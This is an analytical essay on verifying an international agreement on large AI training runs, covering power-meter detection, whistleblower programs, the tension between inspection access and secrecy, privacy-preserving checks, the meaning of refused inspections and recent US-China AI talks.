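Clean results from a few visits are weak evidence that everyone is complying. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance, before any inspections, that one of the 1,000 sites was breaking the agreement. Fifty perfect inspections that found nothing would lower that chance only to about 49 percent.

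Monitoring every declared site removes the first of the two difficulties, because inspectors are effectively always at the right place. Suppose the power meter worked as well on real buildings as in simulation, detecting 87 percent of training runs that used the best known disguise, and investigators could resolve the false alarms. A day without a confirmed violation at any of the 1,000 sites would then lower the chance that one of them was secretly training from 50 percent to about 12 percent.

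Inspectors could also use meter readings to choose which sites to visit. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, the five-minute test flagged about 11, and the violator was among them 96 percent of the time when it used no disguise. Visiting those 11 would be far more productive than visiting 50 at random. Meters don't offer this advantage at undeclared sites, where inspectors depend on satellite images, purchase records and informants.

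### Whistleblowers

One person who knows where a secret training run is taking place can save inspectors hundreds of visits. That person can also alert them while the run is still going on and explain what the machines are doing.

Large AI projects involve many people who might report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the technicians, builders and suppliers who would also have to be involved. If each person independently had the same chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be

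1 − (1 − chance per person)<sup>number of people</sup>

The following figures are only illustrative.

| People who know | 0.1 percent chance each | 1 percent chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 percent | 18 percent |
| 287 | 25 percent | 94 percent |

A program that made each person slightly more willing to speak would do more than a large increase in random visits if 287 people were involved, but its effect would be much smaller with 20 people. Each person's chance of speaking is also not independent of the others', because a government would choose the most loyal people for a secret project and watch them closely. The Soviet germ weapons program went years without a high-level defection despite employing far more people.

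Baker and colleagues describe how an agreement could make whistleblowing safer. Encrypted messages may not protect an employee whose computer and home are under surveillance, so the company would regularly send all its relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors controlled. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that a long conversation would not give a whistleblower away.

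An employee may also have useful knowledge without realizing it. During the visit, employees could read the parts of the company's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer whose screen neither the company nor the inspectors could see. A researcher might notice that a project had used far more chips than the company had declared. Employees would report only discrepancies, so the inspectors would not need to see the technical details.

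Rewards could help too, although people who report their own government may need asylum more than money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that their information leads to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. A similar scheme for AI could attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when inspectors can independently confirm the report.

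These programs become impractical for very large companies. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to focus on those most likely to know something. A company might also leave its best-informed employees off the list, but inspectors could check the list against published research and social media, and the employees who did attend could report the omission.

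Automation may weaken the evidence that insiders can provide. As AI systems take over more programming and research, a developer may need fewer people for a secret training run, so fewer could report it. People would probably still build data centers, repair the machines and give the orders, but they may not know what the machines are computing. Their reports would therefore be more likely to lead inspectors to a hidden site than to reveal forbidden work at a declared one.

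## What does the missing signature do to the bargain over access?

Inspectors can partly make up for the missing signature if they get more access to a data center's code, network traffic and staff. But a rival government could use the same access to steal trade secrets or prepare an attack. Some scholars conclude from this that agreements on AI will probably fail. Their argument has four premises:

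1. If forbidden work looks like lawful work, inspectors need more access to tell them apart.
2. If a technology has many other uses, that access exposes more secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.
3. A state won't sign if granting the access would harm it more than the agreement would help it.
4. Forbidden AI training looks like lawful computing, and AI has uses throughout the economy and the military.

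### Distinguishability and integration

Much of this argument comes from *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which defines distinguishability as how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. AI chips would score badly on all four. The same factories make the chips for lawful and forbidden training, operators install them in the same buildings, and switching between the two uses takes only a change of program.

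Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Suppose inspectors visited a civilian drone factory to enforce a limit on armed drones. They might also learn how the company's best power systems work and how many military drones the country could build in a war.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies by these two properties. Several technologies changed over time, so there are 29 cases in all.

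| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites (2 cases). States reached agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, artillery and others (16 cases). Many agreements, with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology, early rockets and others (6 cases). Some agreements, often narrow or with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 (5 cases). Almost no agreements |

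They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system of inspections.

The best evidence comes from missiles and space rockets, which became easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence knew where the main Soviet space launch sites were, but the Soviets used the same boosters and facilities for missiles and spacecraft. The United States therefore asked to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s both countries had put their missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

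Peaceful satellites became harder to tell apart from weapons over the same period. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, American officials trusted their own intelligence to detect a violation. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Talks failed in 1979, 1982 and 1989.

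Bad relations between the superpowers can't fully explain this, because the two countries signed a second missile agreement in June 1979, while their first anti-satellite talks were making no progress.

The nuclear precedent is more encouraging for AI. An enrichment plant can make fuel for reactors or for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted these inspections partly because a visit reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Moscow would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But they mentioned no danger to secrets outside the civilian nuclear program, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

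### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe think efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect any difference between military and civilian AI to lie deep in the source code, which states will refuse to show because showing it could expose other weapons and products.

This forecast goes beyond the paper's evidence. Its list leaves out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons, so it would exclude AI chips and much AI software. According to the paper, states gained little from limiting such things and had no reason to negotiate. Governments that fear advanced AI might have a much stronger reason to do so. The dead zone also contains only five cases, one of which is motor vehicles.

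They were also writing about limits on military AI, whereas Daley's agreement would cover every large training run, whatever its purpose. Its inspectors would need to tell declared computing from undeclared, rather than military models from civilian ones. The two governments could make undeclared computing easier to identify by requiring registration and records.

Governments can also influence how much an inspection exposes. Daley notes that one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces, so an inspector could learn about all of them. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, partly to make later inspections less risky. A state could go further and do its largest training runs in buildings used for nothing else, much as nuclear plants stand apart from other industry. It would lose some flexibility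 because the armed forces could not borrow idle chips there.

### When reassurance becomes a threat

The premise that states weigh access against security comes from *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, an article that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman published in 2020. In Daley's summary, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is therefore possible only if

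least access that reassures the inspecting state ≤ most access the inspected state can safely give

Low distinguishability raises the amount of access inspectors need, and high integration lowers the amount a state can safely grant. Even counting chips can be a problem. Harack and colleagues note that finding every chip at its declared location would help inspectors. But if an army depends on those chips, an enemy could use a list of their locations to choose targets.

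Harack and colleagues explain that the conflict is worst when the information is very sensitive and the check reveals a lot besides compliance. It is milder when foreign intelligence agencies already know most of what inspectors would see, since the state then loses little by letting them in.

### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear test ban talks of 1963 fit this inequality closely. Inspections would have helped show whether ambiguous tremors were earthquakes or secret tests, but they would also have given foreigners a chance to spy. The Soviets offered three inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven, and there was no number both would accept.

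Both numbers, three and seven, were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Neither came from a scientist, Daley writes. Suppose there were 50 doubtful tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 14 percent chance with seven. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither number would have let them check every one.

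Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to show how politicians used technical doubts. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed everything would go well for the cheater, while supporters emphasized the difficulty and the risk of getting caught.

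The power meter for data centers could cause the same dispute. In simulation, it missed 13 percent of training runs that used the best known disguise. An opponent could call that proof that nobody can verify an agreement. A supporter could reply that the disguise nearly doubled the computation a run needed and still left an 87 percent chance of detection.

### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's main claim is that verification problems in AI are linked, so solving one can make another worse. Even if a laboratory sends inspectors only regular totals of its chip use, an analyst could combine them with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and published research to work out how often the laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly the country could mobilize its chips in an emergency. The laboratory also has to worry about what better AI systems might later extract from the same stored data.

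The laboratory therefore shares less, and the inspectors become less certain that it is complying. Officials and politicians whose approval the agreement needs can point to this uncertainty and demand stricter checks. Those checks would expose more secrets, which makes the laboratory even more reluctant to share. Better monitoring tools can speed up this cycle, because a tool that detects forbidden training well may also be useful for spying.

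At the data center in Virginia whose power swings reached the grid, the rhythm of those swings changed several times in a year, probably because the operators had reorganized how they divided the work. A foreign inspector with a power meter there would have had evidence of training, and also a record of when the company changed its methods.

The loop is plausible, but Daley offers no measurement of how strong it is. Suppose each round of concern produces new demands for access that are a fraction *r* as large as the ones before. The demands would add up to

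total demand = first demand ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the total is twice the first demand, and negotiators could probably plan for it. At 0.9 the total is ten times the first demand, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. History suggests that the loop can settle. In the 1980s American and Soviet officials feared that inspections under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles would expose other weapons, but they accepted very intrusive inspections with a fixed end date. However, the inspectors were counting missiles, which are much easier to identify than a computation.

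To slow the loop, Daley proposes a standard he calls filterability. Under it, the equipment would separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, instead of relying on the promise inspectors often make to ignore whatever is irrelevant. The inspected state could check what the equipment had collected, kept and passed on. He says it remains "conjecture" whether this can work against a determined state. He cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, none of which involved a state adversary.

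### Checks that reveal only the answer

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic. They propose that the two states jointly build and guard a neutral data center, where neither can see the other's data. A check would work like this:

1. While the operator's machines run, trusted hardware produces short codes that identify the program, the data and the model without revealing them.
2. The operator later sends the real files, encrypted, to the neutral data center. The codes show whether they are the same files.
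3. The other state supplies its tests, which can also stay secret.
4. The neutral computers run the tests on the files and release only the results.

An article in Lawfare argues that such techniques could let the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without revealing their secrets.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the codes. Adding new features would take years, and nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore also suggest separate devices in the network, which the two states could make together in an older type of factory because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. The researchers think the devices might take as little as several months of focused work, but acknowledge many open questions about the cost and difficulty of installing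 them at scale.

A yes-or-no result can reveal very little. Suppose 1,000 sites each reported once a day for a year whether they were complying. The reports would contain at most 365,000 bits, or about 46 kilobytes. A model with a trillion weights takes up more than 40 million times as much, so nobody could steal one through the reports alone.

But even a few bits of data can be sensitive. A daily report on whether a large training run was under way would reveal a laboratory's schedule to its rivals. No filter could remove that information, because the purpose of Daley's agreement is to give advance warning of large runs.

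An operator would also fear that a rival had written one of the secret tests to extract something useful, or to fail an honest site. Harack and colleagues hope that competent states could check each other's tools well enough to prevent this. The scheme depends on very strong computer security and can check only data centers that inspectors know about. The field is still at an early stage. Cankaya presents a design for rival states in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* as a working draft and asks outside experts to point out its mistakes.

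Narrow sensors are a simpler option. A sealed power meter could analyze its own readings and send out only an alarm, so inspectors would never see how the computing work varied over time. The operator would need to be sure that the meter sent nothing else, and the inspectors that the operator had not tampered with it. Both could examine a simple meter far more easily than an AI chip.

### How certain is certain enough?

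In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) draw on experience from nuclear policy to warn people who work on AI verification against planning for the worst case. Governments find such planning hard to avoid when a technology could do enormous damage, and AI has many possible worst cases, such as a rival reaching a critical level of ability first. But no agreement can satisfy a state that demands protection against every imaginable way of cheating.

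American officials accepted less than certainty when they wanted an agreement. In 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz rejected Soviet proposals on anti-satellite weapons because of verification problems. Four years later, as Harack and colleagues recall, he defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by testifying that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." The missile treaty did have much stronger checks, so his two positions were not simply contradictory.

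How reliably inspectors need to detect violations depends on what an undetected one could do. Missing some secret training runs would be acceptable if each would only narrow a rival's lead, but even a 5 percent chance of missing one might be too much if it could give a state lasting dominance. Governments disagree about how dangerous such a run would be, and they can't resolve that disagreement with better sensors.

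Panda and McKeon acknowledge that the available technology has also limited nuclear verification, but they consider domestic and international politics the main obstacle. The late 1980s offer some support for this. As relations improved, the superpowers accepted missile inspections that had been unthinkable in 1964. But they failed to agree on anti-satellite weapons in the same years. Political will was necessary, but not enough when the weapon looked like an ordinary spacecraft and inspections would have exposed too much.

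### What a refusal means

Innocent operators also have secrets to protect, so they may refuse access too. If they refuse almost as often as guilty operators, a refusal is weak evidence of a violation. How often innocent operators refuse depends on what inspectors ask to see.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 percent chance that a site is breaking the agreement, and that 95 percent of guilty operators would refuse a full inspection.

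| Type of check | Innocent operators who refuse | Chance of guilt after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to code and staff | 80 percent | 12 percent |
| Narrow check that many operators don't yet trust | 20 percent | 35 percent |
| Narrow check that nearly all operators trust | 5 percent | 68 percent |

So a check that protects secrets is useful even if the operator turns it down. The essay *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* goes further, arguing that if a check would demonstrably protect a government's secrets, "the refusal tells you everything the audit would have". That is too strong, because in the last row of the table about one refusal in three still comes from an innocent operator, whom a good audit would clear. A government might also doubt that the device is as safe as its designers believe.

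Iraq shows that obstruction can be weak evidence of hidden weapons. It obstructed UN inspectors in the early 1990s, when it was hiding a biological weapons program, and continued after it had admitted to the program and lost the factory, when it had much less to hide. Harack and colleagues cite research finding that Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors because he feared they would learn about his security services and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime. Inspectors could therefore infer little from the obstruction about which weapons Iraq still had.

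A refusal is more revealing when the request is narrow and would settle a specific question. North Korea's refusal to open two suspected waste sites was more suspicious than a general objection to foreign visitors, because the waste could have shown whether its plutonium declaration was true. Inspectors at a data center could offer a choice of checks, such as a sealed meter, a test in a neutral data center or interviews with a few engineers. Each would expose different secrets, so an innocent operator should be able to accept at least one. An operator who rejected them all and suggested no alternative would look much more suspicious than one who rejected a single check.

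Who asks for access also matters. *AI needs trust*, an article from the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, argues that a country with its own leading AI laboratories could use inspections to spy on competitors, or go easy on its own companies. It recommends inspectors from countries without such laboratories, such as Australia. Innocent operators would have less reason to turn them away, so a refusal would be stronger evidence of wrongdoing. But the article acknowledges that Beijing would probably not see a US ally such as Australia as neutral.

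If the agreement makes refusing an inspection a violation, innocent operators have a strong reason to cooperate, but a state has to decide before signing whether it can tolerate the inspections.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September fall far short of inspections. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House described the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and that China's State Council used almost the same words. The AI passages the article quotes from the two governments contain no limit on training and no method of verification.

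The plan to share methods for testing models would help each government check its own companies, but it would not let either check the other's. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. As of 17 November, two days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, officials had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

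At the Shenzhen summit, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, had earlier described mistrust and accusations of AI theft as obstacles to cooperation. A government that suspects its rival of stealing AI secrets is unlikely to welcome that rival's inspectors.

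For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend regulating what states do instead of what they possess, and an incident channel comes close to this. It requires no access to data centers, so it exposes few secrets. But as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, other states can respond only after the damage is done. The channel also relies on each government to report its own accidents.

Researchers from both countries are discussing more ambitious arrangements. On 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, technical proofs and infrastructure. The methods vary in maturity, and the researchers say finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing and work with the authorities.
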